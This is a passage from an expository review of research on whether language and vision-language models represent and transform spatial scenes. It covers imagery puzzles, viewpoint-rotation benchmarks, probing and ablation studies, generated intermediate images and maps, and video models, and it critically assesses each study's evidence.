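For comparison, 100 adults each solved 15 of the puzzles. They listened to recorded instructions, so that seeing a printed letter could not influence the shape they imagined, and they were not allowed to draw. The models read the instructions as text.

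Since a puzzle can have several good answers, 376 other people rated how well each answer matched a drawing of the intended result, on a scale from 1 to 5. These raters gave high marks to literal answers such as "bd", so McCarty and Morales also rated every answer and averaged the two sets of ratings.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
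| People | 2.85 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

The top three models reliably outscored people. McCarty and Morales say o3 did too, but its result (p = 0.0067) misses the 0.0028 threshold they set to allow for multiple comparisons. People answered "I don't know" 54 times, and the models never did. Even if each of those answers was scored as a 1, together they lowered the human average by only about 0.07 points.

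McCarty and Morales argue that the models probably solved the puzzles with descriptions. The models received no images, and their performance depended on how much reasoning they could write. GPT-5's score fell from 3.35 to 2.04 at the minimum reasoning effort. Having o3 generate an image at each step lowered its score to 2.77. A description could work for a puzzle like this. For example, a D is a half-disc with its flat side on the left, and a left turn puts the flat side at the bottom. A half-disc with a hook hanging from the middle of its flat side fits the description of an umbrella.

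They see a parallel in people. Participants who reported vivid imagery did no better than the rest, and the one participant who reported no mental imagery had the fifth-highest score. If descriptions are enough to solve these puzzles, solving them cannot settle the dispute between Kosslyn and Pylyshyn in favour of mental pictures.

### What a defender of mental pictures can reply

All of these scores are compatible with the view that human imagery is picture-like. A machine that solves the puzzles with descriptions shows that pictures are unnecessary, but people may still use them. McCarty and Morales's later results fit this possibility. In *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models* (2026), they report that people and models made radically different mistakes on many of the puzzles, and they warn that similar scores may come from different computations.

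It is also unclear whether the best models relied on descriptions. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro were trained on images as well as text, and they could use representations learned from images even when the prompt was only text. McCarty and Morales doubt that the models form pictures internally, partly because models are poor at composing images, but o3's trouble with an external image generator is weak evidence about its hidden states.

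Models trained only on text would be a cleaner test. The study included three, Qwen 3, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and none reached the human average. The strongest evidence for descriptions therefore comes from models trained on many pictures. The text-only models may simply have been weaker, so their failure does not show that training on images is necessary.

McCarty and Morales raise a third possibility, that imagining how objects look and imagining where they are are separate abilities. People without visual imagery usually do well on tasks such as mental rotation. They may therefore be using a spatial representation that is neither a picture nor a set of sentences, and a language model might use one too.

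Some of the successes could also come from a shortcut, in which a model associates a D and a J with an umbrella without turning the D. One test would be to turn the D to the right instead, which makes it look like a bowl. A model that still answered "umbrella" would be relying on the letters alone. Memorization is a less likely explanation, because 48 of the 60 puzzles were new and no model solved all of the old ones.

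### Turning around in a room

When puzzles allow free-form answers, it is hard to tell which step went wrong. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* uses a stricter problem. Each problem in its benchmark, VRUBench, describes a person who turns on the spot in a room and sees one object in each direction. After the last turn, the model has to name the object in view, or answer "unknown" if the person has not faced that way before. Every turn is 0, 90, 180, 270 or 360 degrees, to the left or right. The benchmark has 19,591 problems, each with two to five turns.

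Here is one with four turns, with the direction measured clockwise from the start:

| Turn | Direction afterwards | Object in view |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0° | plate |
| Left 90° | 270° | faucet |
| Right 180° | 90° | wardrobe |
| Left 360° | 90° | wardrobe |
| Left 90° | 0° | ? |

The last turn brings the person back to the plate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, answered "unknown".

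Arithmetic is enough to solve the problem. If aᵢ is the size of turn i and sᵢ is +1 for a right turn and −1 for a left turn, the final direction is

θ = (s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ) mod 360

where "mod 360" means dropping full circles. A solver then needs only a list of which object lies in which direction. A person might picture the room instead, and either method gives the right answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a few of the models, answering either immediately or after reasoning in writing. The first row is a calculated score for a shortcut.

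| | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (calculated) | 88 | 78 | 71 | 65 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, at once | 88.6 | 74.2 | 67.5 | 62.3 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, at once | 50.0 | 51.9 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 81.3 | 63.7 | 49.4 | 39.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, at once | 77.5 | 71.0 | 67.5 | 64.4 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning | 97.9 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
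| Gemini 3 Flash, at once | 84.2 | 77.2 | 73.2 | 69.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 93.2 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 76.7 | 86.3 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The shortcut uses only the last turn. If that turn is 0 or 360 degrees, the view has not changed, so the shortcut repeats the last object. Otherwise, it answers "unknown". If the five sizes of turn are equally common, the first part applies to 40 percent of problems and is always right. The second part is right whenever the person ends up facing a new direction, which happens in about 48 percent of two-turn problems and 25 percent of five-turn problems. Only the remaining problems, in which the person turns back to an earlier view, require a model to keep track of direction.

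No model scored much above this shortcut when answering immediately, and Qwen2.5-32B scored within five points of it at every length. Qwen2.5-32B may not have used the shortcut, but a score in the seventies is not evidence that a model follows the turns.

With reasoning, Qwen3-VL-32B scored far above the shortcut, and its score fell only about two points from two turns to five. The paper's conclusion that current models perform poorly holds for most of the models it tested, but not for this one. The paper's limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens may also have lowered some models' scores. Reasoning improved Qwen3-32B's score on two turns but lowered it on five, which would be expected if the limit cut off its longer solutions.

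In two samples of reasoning, models reached the same answer by different methods. The problem describes a person who starts facing a window, turns right 180 degrees to face a mirror, turns left 180 degrees back to the window, and turns right 180 degrees again. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote down the direction after each turn, starting from 0 degrees, and found that the last one matched the mirror's. Qwen3-8B noted that the earlier right turn from the window had led to a mirror, so this one probably would too. Only the first method works for any series of turns, because the second needs the same turn to have occurred before.

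A model that writes down each new direction transforms it step by step, and anyone can read the intermediate states. But the model updates only a single number, which contains no information about how the room looks. Whether this counts as simulation depends on how much a spatial representation must contain.

The paper also reports that vision-language models consistently beat text-only models of the same family, even though the test has no pictures. This was true for four of the five matched pairs that answered immediately, but in the fifth, the text-only Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.8 percent and its vision-language counterpart scored 59.8 percent. Training on images may help models solve spatial problems given in words, but these scores do not establish that it generally does.

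### From the turns to the object

To find out why models fail when they answer immediately, the researchers trained linear probes on the hidden states at the end of each instruction to turn. At most layers, the probes identified the size and direction of the turn, both of which the instruction states, with over 99 percent accuracy. The direction the person now faces was much harder to identify, because the model has to combine all the turns so far. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probe accuracy for this direction rose over the first 20 of 28 layers and then fell.

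After the first turn, the new direction depends only on that turn, so a probe can succeed even if the model has not combined any turns. Reporting accuracy separately for each turn would show how much of the result comes from these easy cases.

The researchers then looked for the components that choose the answer. They examined attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from one position in the text to another, with a technique called path patching. It works as follows for the plate problem:

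1. Run the model on the original problem, where the answer is "plate".
2. Run it again with the last turn reversed. A right turn of 90 degrees leads to a new direction, so the answer is now "unknown".
3. Repeat the original run, but replace the output of one head with its output from the reversed run, keeping the other heads as they were.
4. Measure how far the model's preference moves from "plate" towards "unknown".

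Let D be the model's score for "plate" minus its score for "unknown". The effect of the head is

φ = (D_patched − D_original) / (D_reversed − D_original)

If D is 2 in the original run, −2 in the reversed run and 1 after the replacement, φ is (1 − 2)/(−2 − 2) = 0.25, so that head accounts for a quarter of the change.

Only a few heads had a sizeable effect, nearly all of them after layer 20. One attended to every possible answer in the text, and two others attended mainly to the answer the model went on to give. A fourth attended to the word "unknown". Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "unknown" to 65.8 percent of problems, although that should be right for only about 35 percent. Disabling the fourth head reduced the figure to 40.7 percent. Disabling the most influential heads also lowered accuracy sharply, while disabling random heads did not.

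The researchers conclude from this that the model works out which way the person faces but fails to connect that direction to the object seen there. The evidence is indirect. The probes often could not recover the direction, so the model may have given some wrong answers because it had the wrong direction rather than because it failed to connect the direction to an object. Checking only the answers to problems where the probe recovers the right direction would separate these two errors.

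Training the heads gives the diagnosis some support. When the researchers trained only the 32 most influential heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on new problems of the same kind, accuracy rose from 48.7 to 78.7 percent. The last-turn shortcut would score only slightly lower, so the heads could have learned something like it. Training the whole model raised accuracy to 96.3 percent, which the shortcut cannot explain, but lowered scores on two tests of general ability.

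### Removing the direction between words and images

If training on images changes how a model handles spatial problems in words, it should leave some trace in the hidden states. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for one by comparing how models represent text and images. They averaged the vectors for text, averaged the vectors for images, and took the direction from one average to the other:

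v = (μ_text − μ_image) / ‖μ_text − μ_image‖

Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of one. For Chameleon-7B, a model from Meta that represents words and pieces of images as entries in one vocabulary, they averaged the vocabulary's vectors. For most other models, they averaged hidden states. They then gave the models problems in words alone and removed this direction from the hidden states as the models worked:

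h ← h − α(h·v)v

Here α sets how much to remove. With α = 1, this ablation removes both the average along the direction and the deviation from that average, while the ablation in the previous section removed only the deviation.

In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at a single layer lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a navigation task, in which the model determines whether a list of movements leads back to the start. Accuracy on Boolean logic, such as evaluating "not True or False", rose by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions produced as large a difference between the two tasks. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a similar model trained only on text, lowered its navigation score by 2 points.

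This headline result is weaker than it looks. The navigation questions have yes-or-no answers, and Chameleon-7B got only about 42 percent right before the ablation, which is worse than guessing, and about 14 percent after it. A model that lost its spatial ability but still answered yes or no would score about 50 percent, so many of the new errors must come from something else, such as a bias towards one answer or failing to give a usable answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that accuracy on these questions partly reflects such changes, and they base their strongest claims on other tasks.

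### Mental rotation and perspective-taking in words

Those other tasks include mental rotation and perspective-taking posed in words, some taken from SPACE. Every question has four choices, so guessing would score 25 percent. Chameleon-7B could not do these tasks, so the evidence comes from two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the ablation. Dashes mark tasks on which the smaller model was too close to chance to test.

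| Task | 32B before | 32B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental rotation, easy | 78 | 23 | 32 | 19 |
| Mental rotation, hard | 61 | 15 | – | – |
| Mental rotation, SPACE | 43 | 26 | – | – |
| Perspective-taking, easy | 54 | 32 | 59 | 27 |
| Perspective-taking, hard | 62 | 36 | 69 | 26 |
| Perspective-taking, SPACE | 59 | 33 | 49 | 27 |

The drops are largest for mental rotation, but Zhang and colleagues caution that part of the loss comes from unfinished answers. After the ablation, the 32B model completed only 40 percent of its answers to the rotation problems, down from 77 percent, which would explain why its score on the hard problems fell below chance. Accuracy among the completed answers also seems to have fallen by about half.

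The perspective-taking results are better evidence. With the direction removed, both models still completed about 99 percent of their answers, but their accuracy fell towards chance. Removing random directions instead changed accuracy by no more than four points. Answering the questions evidently depends on something along the original direction.

It is less clear that the direction the models need is spatial. When Zhang and colleagues asked the 8B model to track objects' colours through a series of repaintings, the ablation lowered its accuracy from 100 to 79 percent after three changes and from 96 to 44 percent after twelve. The 32B model's accuracy fell from 100 to 29 percent on recalling the colours and materials in a description that contained no spatial relations, but only from 58 to 56 percent on a logic task about who tells the truth. In the 32B model, the direction seems to matter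 for keeping track of what a scene contains, regardless of where things are.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, ablating the direction had almost no effect on the navigation task. In the 32B model, it lowered accuracy by 13 points in one set of tests and raised it by 39 in another. If the direction carried a general sense of space, ablating it should make these models worse at following a path too.

### Why this does not show an image

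Even if a model needs this direction to solve spatial problems, it might not form an image. The direction contributes a single number to each hidden state, which is far too little to lay out a scene. The rest of the state could hold either a spatial layout or a list of objects and their positions, and this number could affect whether later layers use that information. Removing the direction would disrupt that use in both cases.

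The method used to find the direction does not establish what it represents, because the average text and image vectors it separates could differ in many ways unrelated to layout. Zhang and colleagues found that they could predict from the full hidden states whether a path in the navigation task ended ahead of the start or behind it, with 83 to 90 percent accuracy (always giving the more common answer would score 67 percent). The removed directions alone predicted this poorly, so what they contribute is apparently not a record of where the path ends.

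The direction also does not always depend on training with images. Zhang and colleagues took one from Qwen2.5-VL and removed it from Qwen2.5-7B, a related model trained only on text. Performance on spatial tasks again fell more than performance on logic tasks, by 18.5 points. In this family, training on images seems to strengthen a structure that training on text had already produced. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the term "vision-shaped" to leave the format open, and they state that their experiments do not show whether a model constructs an image-like scene.

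Evidence for a picture-like format would have to fit Kosslyn's description of one. In a text-only rotation problem, researchers could look for hidden states laid out like the object and check whether the whole layout turns when the described object does.

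## Models that draw, generate or map the changed view

If a model fails rotation problems because it cannot transform a scene internally, supplying the transformed scene should raise its score. Researchers have tried four ways of supplying it. A separate program can render the turned object, or the model can generate a picture (or a set of picture-like vectors), generate a video, or write a map of the scene.

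A model simulates the change only if the new state is correct and the answer depends on it. A higher score alone would not show this. The version of Khazoum and colleagues' network that never turned its grid scored as well as the version that did. The most direct test of dependence is to replace the state with a wrong one and see whether the answer changes.

### A renderer that does the turning

Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a program that holds a three-dimensional copy of each object and rotates it on command. Each of the test's 40 problems shows a stack of cubes and three alternatives. Two of the alternatives show the same stack from other angles, and the model has to pick the one that doesn't. Without the program, GPT-5.2 got 50 percent right, compared with 33 percent for guessing and about 79 percent for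 people in an earlier study.

A command such as "left:30" turns an object 30 degrees from its current view, and the program returns a picture of the result. The instructions required at least five rounds of commands, because the model otherwise tended to answer at once. Over ten runs, the model scored between 50 and 62.5 percent. Its best run solved only five more problems than it had without help. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 45 to 52 percent.

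A reset command, which returns every object to a standard view where matching stacks look identical, raised accuracy much more, to between 85 and 97.5 percent. The model can therefore compare the rendered pictures, and its answers can depend on them. Its difficulty was lining up the stacks. When Hayashi and Hirata asked it to turn one view until it matched another, it succeeded for 14 of 80 pairs, given up to 12 rounds for each. VGGT, the network trained to estimate camera positions, worked out the turn in one step for 41 of the 80.

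An image tool helped o3 much more with rotated letters than with stacks of cubes. The letters turn only in the picture plane, but a stack of cubes can turn about any axis, so the model has to choose an axis and a direction as well as an angle.

Hayashi and Hirata conclude that the models can neither read the images properly nor direct the renderer. They say the models are insensitive to depth and to motion between two pictures, cannot predict what a small turn will reveal, and fall back on verbal descriptions of the parts. Some of the evidence is weak. GPT-5.2 identified a 15-degree turn in only one of six directions, and since it answered "right" four times, the one success may have been luck. In another test, the model could request a full circle of views and look for a match. It scored only 52.5 percent, but a circle about one axis may never include the matching view. When asked to draw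 an object after a 30-degree turn, four image generators returned the original picture unchanged.

The reset result suggests that GPT-5.2 has trouble relating different views of an object, rather than reading pictures in general. The renderer can carry out a turn but can't choose which one to make, and choosing requires some idea of what the turn will do.

### Pictures as steps in the reasoning

A model that generates its own pictures has to do both. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BAGEL, an open model that produces text and images, to reason in three ways: leaving out the state of the scene, writing it as coordinates or grids of symbols, or generating a picture after each step.

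Their theory predicts a trade-off. They show that the error in the final answer is at most the sum of two kinds of error:

answer error ≤ Σ (errors in reasoning steps) + Σ (errors in generated states)

Leaving out the states makes the second sum zero, but it makes the reasoning steps harder because the model has to track everything implicitly. A picture makes the reasoning easier if it contains information the next step needs, but it can also be wrong.

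Generated pictures helped the model work out where holes appear when a punched sheet of paper unfolds, follow a series of changes to a scene, and predict the path of a bouncing ball. On the paper-unfolding task, a model trained with pictures needed less than a quarter as many examples to match one trained with written states. Pictures also helped on the task closest to mental rotation, in which the model sees a stack of cubes from three sides and answers a question about another side.

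Generated images did not help with mazes or with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. One or two pairs of coordinates describe everything that changes in these puzzles, so a picture adds little. The model may not need to write the coordinates down. When Wu and colleagues masked the coordinates in the maze reasoning, probes could still recover the position almost perfectly from the fine-tuned model's hidden states.

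For the stacks of cubes, Wu and colleagues also checked whether the intermediate views had the right shape. Written views were almost never right for the larger stacks, while generated pictures scored above 50 percent at every size. But about half the problems ask for the side opposite a given view, which is that view flipped left to right, so a model that had learned only to flip pictures could get about half of them right. Generated pictures also improved answers by roughly 10 percent on stacks larger than any in training, which is better evidence of a general skill.

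The main experiments compare models trained to reason in different ways, rather than testing one model with correct and incorrect pictures. Learning to draw the scenes may have improved BAGEL's hidden states, in which case some of the benefit would remain even if the model ignored the picture it had drawn.

### Models that ignore their generated states

Some models ignore what they generate. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) examined four systems that reason partly in vectors. For a few steps, such a model feeds its hidden states back in as input instead of writing words. These vectors are meant to work as imagined pictures, so training pushes them towards an encoding of a helpful image.

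Viveiros and colleagues replaced the vectors with zeros, random noise or the encoding of part of an unrelated picture, or removed them altogether. On both main benchmarks, every model stayed within two percentage points of its normal accuracy under at least one of these changes. Supplying vectors from the correct helpful image barely improved the answers, probably because the helpful images in training were mostly cropped from the original picture, which the model already had. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) similarly found that, in several settings, keeping only the markers around the vectors preserved 78 to 100 percent of the improvement.

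Viveiros and colleagues then trained one of the systems on a task where the extra image adds useful information. The model sees a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation, and has to choose from four options how a different shape would look after the same rotation. The extra image demonstrates the rotation.

| Vectors the model received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| From the correct image | 86 |
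| Generated by the model | 33 |
| From another problem's image | 30 |
| Random noise | 26 |
| Zeros | 25 |

The model had learned to use a correct state but could not produce one. Its own vectors were hardly better than those from another problem, and a version trained with meaningless placeholders did equally well (34 percent). The comparison with another problem's image is especially useful because those vectors are normal input for the model, while zeros and noise might disrupt it simply by being unusual.

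### Learning to generate a state, then to use it

Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) built WM-VLM to close this gap. They added a small four-layer branch to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained it on similar rotation problems with flat and three-dimensional shapes. The branch generates 361 vectors in the same format as the vision encoder's output for a picture.

In the first stage of training, only the new branch learns. It receives a description of the turn and has to generate the vectors for the picture that would result. It starts from random noise ε and moves towards the correct vectors z along the path

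z(t) = (1 − t)ε + tz

where t runs from 0 to 1. The steps along this path remove noise and do not correspond to intermediate orientations, so each generated turn is a single jump. In the second stage, the language model learns to answer from the states that the branch generates, including faulty ones. When Zha and colleagues combined the two stages from the start, accuracy stayed near chance.

The table compares WM-VLM with the same base model fine-tuned to reason only in text. The last three columns show the results after Zha and colleagues altered the generated vectors. All figures are percentages, and random guessing would score 25%.

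| Test | Text only | WM-VLM | Vectors shuffled | Vectors random | Vectors zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, similar to training | 48.3 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 23.5 | 14.0 |
| Flat shapes, unlike training | 46.2 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| 3D, familiar shapes | 71.8 | 91.0 | 81.0 | 23.3 | 15.5 |
| 3D, new shapes with a familiar number of cubes | 44.5 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 25.0 | 16.0 |
| 3D, unlike training | 55.5 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 20.4 | 14.4 |

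WM-VLM beat the text-only model by 16.3 to 39.25 percentage points. The extra pictures in its training cannot be the only reason, because Mirage, an earlier system trained on the same problems to generate picture-like vectors, did no better than the text-only model on flat shapes.

The answers clearly depend on the generated vectors. It is harder to judge how much they depend on the correct turned shape, because replacing the vectors with zeros pushed accuracy well below chance, which suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. A stricter test would insert the state for a different turn and check whether the model picks the wrong choice that matches that turn.

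Another version of the system generated actual pixels and scored 47.3 percent on the first test in the table. Replacing its pictures with blank white ones gave 49.3 percent. This version made no use of the pictures it drew, although its design was almost the same as the other version's.

Zha and colleagues also checked whether WM-VLM's states were correct by finding which of the true turned pictures in the test set each state most resembled. The closest picture was the right one 96.5 percent of the time on familiar flat shapes, but only 13.4 percent of the time on three-dimensional shapes unlike those in training. The model still answered 71.8 percent of the questions about these three-dimensional shapes correctly, and 69.5 percent when the closest picture was wrong.

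A mismatch doesn't make the state useless, because the closest picture might show a similar shape in a similar orientation. But the second stage of training rewards correct answers and does not require the branch to keep generating accurate pictures, so its vectors could drift into a code that helps the model choose an answer without representing the turned object faithfully. Shuffling the vectors lowered the score by at most ten points, which fits a code that is not laid out like a picture. Zha and colleagues explain this result differently, pointing out that each vector already contains information about its position.

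WM-VLM is therefore good evidence of a one-step transformation for flat shapes, because its states are mostly right and its answers depend on them. For new three-dimensional shapes, the answers still depend on the states, but the states often don't match the correct view.

### Maps of a scene

A model can also write out a map of where everything is and use it to work out the new view. *MINDCUBE* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared such maps with extra pictures. Each question in the test shows a few photographs of a scene from different positions and asks, for example, what would be on your left if you stood at the third viewpoint and turned left. The best of 17 models scored 47.6 percent, and guessing would score about 32 percent. GPT-5 answered 93 percent of questions correctly when the camera had only turned on the spot, but 34 percent when the photographs were taken around a central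 object.

Wang and colleagues ran the comparison on 1,050 of the questions with a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The table shows its accuracy in percent. Dashes mark combinations the comparison did not include.

| Method | Before training | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once from the photographs | 37.8 | 52.7 | – |
| The same, with one extra view in between | 37.9 | – | – |
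| Answer at once from a correct map | 32.0 | – | – |
| Reason in words from a correct map | 41.4 | – | – |
| Reason in words from the photographs | 40.5 | 55.4 | 59.1 |
| Write a map, then reason in words | 41.3 | 57.8 | 61.3 |

The extra views were real video frames, so they showed a correct intermediate state, but they made almost no difference, even when the model got two. If the untrained model had lacked only the intermediate views, they should have helped.

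Replacing the photographs with a correct map didn't help much either. The map gave the position of each object and camera on a grid. For example, if it places a plant at (3, 5), a tissue box at (5, 5) and a bottle of hand sanitizer at (7, 5), the sanitizer is furthest from someone standing to the left of the plant and facing right. Working this out only requires comparing coordinates, yet the model was near chance when it answered immediately and reached only 41.4 percent when it reasoned first. Before training, much of the model's trouble was therefore in using a representation of the scene, not just in building one.

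The model did best when trained to write a map and then reason, but the map added little. Adding the map to reasoning raised the score by 2.4 points after training on examples and by 2.2 after reinforcement learning, or about 25 more correct answers each time. Training on answers alone accounts for about 15 points of the model's total gain of 23.5.

It is also unclear how much the answers depended on the maps. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 3.5 points, but the share of maps with every relation between objects correct stayed at 35.3 percent. But when Wang and colleagues always listed the objects in the same spatial order, correct maps became twice as common and accuracy rose to 70.7 percent. The better maps may have improved the answers, or the fixed order may also have made the reasoning easier. Swapping two objects in a finished map and checking whether the answer changes to match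 would help settle this.

*MentalThink* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a sketch instead of a map. The model writes code for a simple sketch, a program renders it, and the model takes the image as input before continuing. On the same MindCube questions, the method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 36.0 to 76.0 percent. Much of this gain may come from the training, which included about 200,000 examples and then reinforcement learning on MindCube's own training questions. In a more controlled comparison, models trained with the same teacher and inputs scored 57.8 percent with sketches, 42.5 percent with text and 41.1 percent with boxes marking the objects. The form of the intermediate state therefore seems to matter, but nobody has shown that a wrong sketch would lead to a correspondingly wrong answer.

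Working out which way to look can help a model even when it doesn't generate a new image. *Ψ-0.6* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can estimate how the camera moved between photographs and generate new views. The model scored at most 51.3 percent on MindCube when it answered directly, and 57.7 percent when it first estimated the camera's movements, picked the photograph that matched the turn in the question and answered from that. The chosen view was a real photograph, so the improvement is evidence that the model can use geometry, but not that it can rely on a view it has generated.

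### Videos of a turning object

Video models seem to offer the most direct evidence of simulation, because they show the object at every stage of the turn. *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (Deng, 2025) tested six of them on figures made of eight or nine cubes. Each model received a picture of a figure and an instruction to move the camera 180 degrees around it, then generated an eight-second video. Human raters and GPT-4o scored the last frame from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the correct view, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success.

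The models were OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.0 and 3.1, Runway Gen4 Turbo, WAN 2.2 and Luma Ray 2. Each attempted 15 rotations, and together they succeeded in 10 of 90 videos (11.1 percent). Veo 3.0 did best, but only with the simplest shapes, and Luma Ray 2 failed every time. Sora 2 solved 51 of the study's 75 puzzles, but its scores on the other four kinds of puzzle imply that only two of the 51 were rotations. In some failures the figure fell apart as it turned, and in others the camera stopped at the wrong angle.

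A video can look convincing and still end with the wrong object, because smooth motion only requires each frame to resemble its neighbours. If one arm of the figure grows slightly in each frame, the change is hard to notice, but the last frame shows a different figure. A half-turn also reveals surfaces that were hidden in the first picture. The model has to fill these in, and it may produce surfaces that are plausible but wrong. Some first pictures may hide a whole cube, in which case no solver could be sure of the final view.

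A video can also have the opposite problem and end correctly after an impossible sequence. *ViDecide* (2026) reports that a version of the video model Wan2.2 reached the right final state in 98.2 percent of its Sokoban videos, but only 50.8 percent passed when a program checked every move. This version generates all the frames together, so the last frame need not follow from the ones before it. The model may not have used the middle frames to reach the end, even though they look like intermediate states. A version that generated the video in steps passed the full check 83.0 percent of the time, almost as often as it reached the right final state (83.5 percent).

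Newer models do better on visual reasoning in general, though the results don't include a separate score for mental rotation. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a score for reaching the goal by a score for following the rules along the way, so a video must do both to score well. Seedance 2.0 scored 51.0 out of 100, ahead of Sora 2 with 36.7 and Veo 3.1 with 32.0. He and colleagues also found that as the models removed noise from a video, later steps mostly refined an early guess and seldom corrected a mistake in it.

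*The Flip Test* (2026) tests whether video models' predictions depend on the details that matter, using pairs of nearly identical scenes with different correct outcomes. For example, an object near the edge of a table falls in one scene and stays put in the other. The 11 models tested seldom changed their prediction between the two scenes. The paper tests predictions of future states, but the same design would work for mental rotation. Given a cube figure and its mirror image, a model that simulates the rotation should produce a different, correct final view for each.
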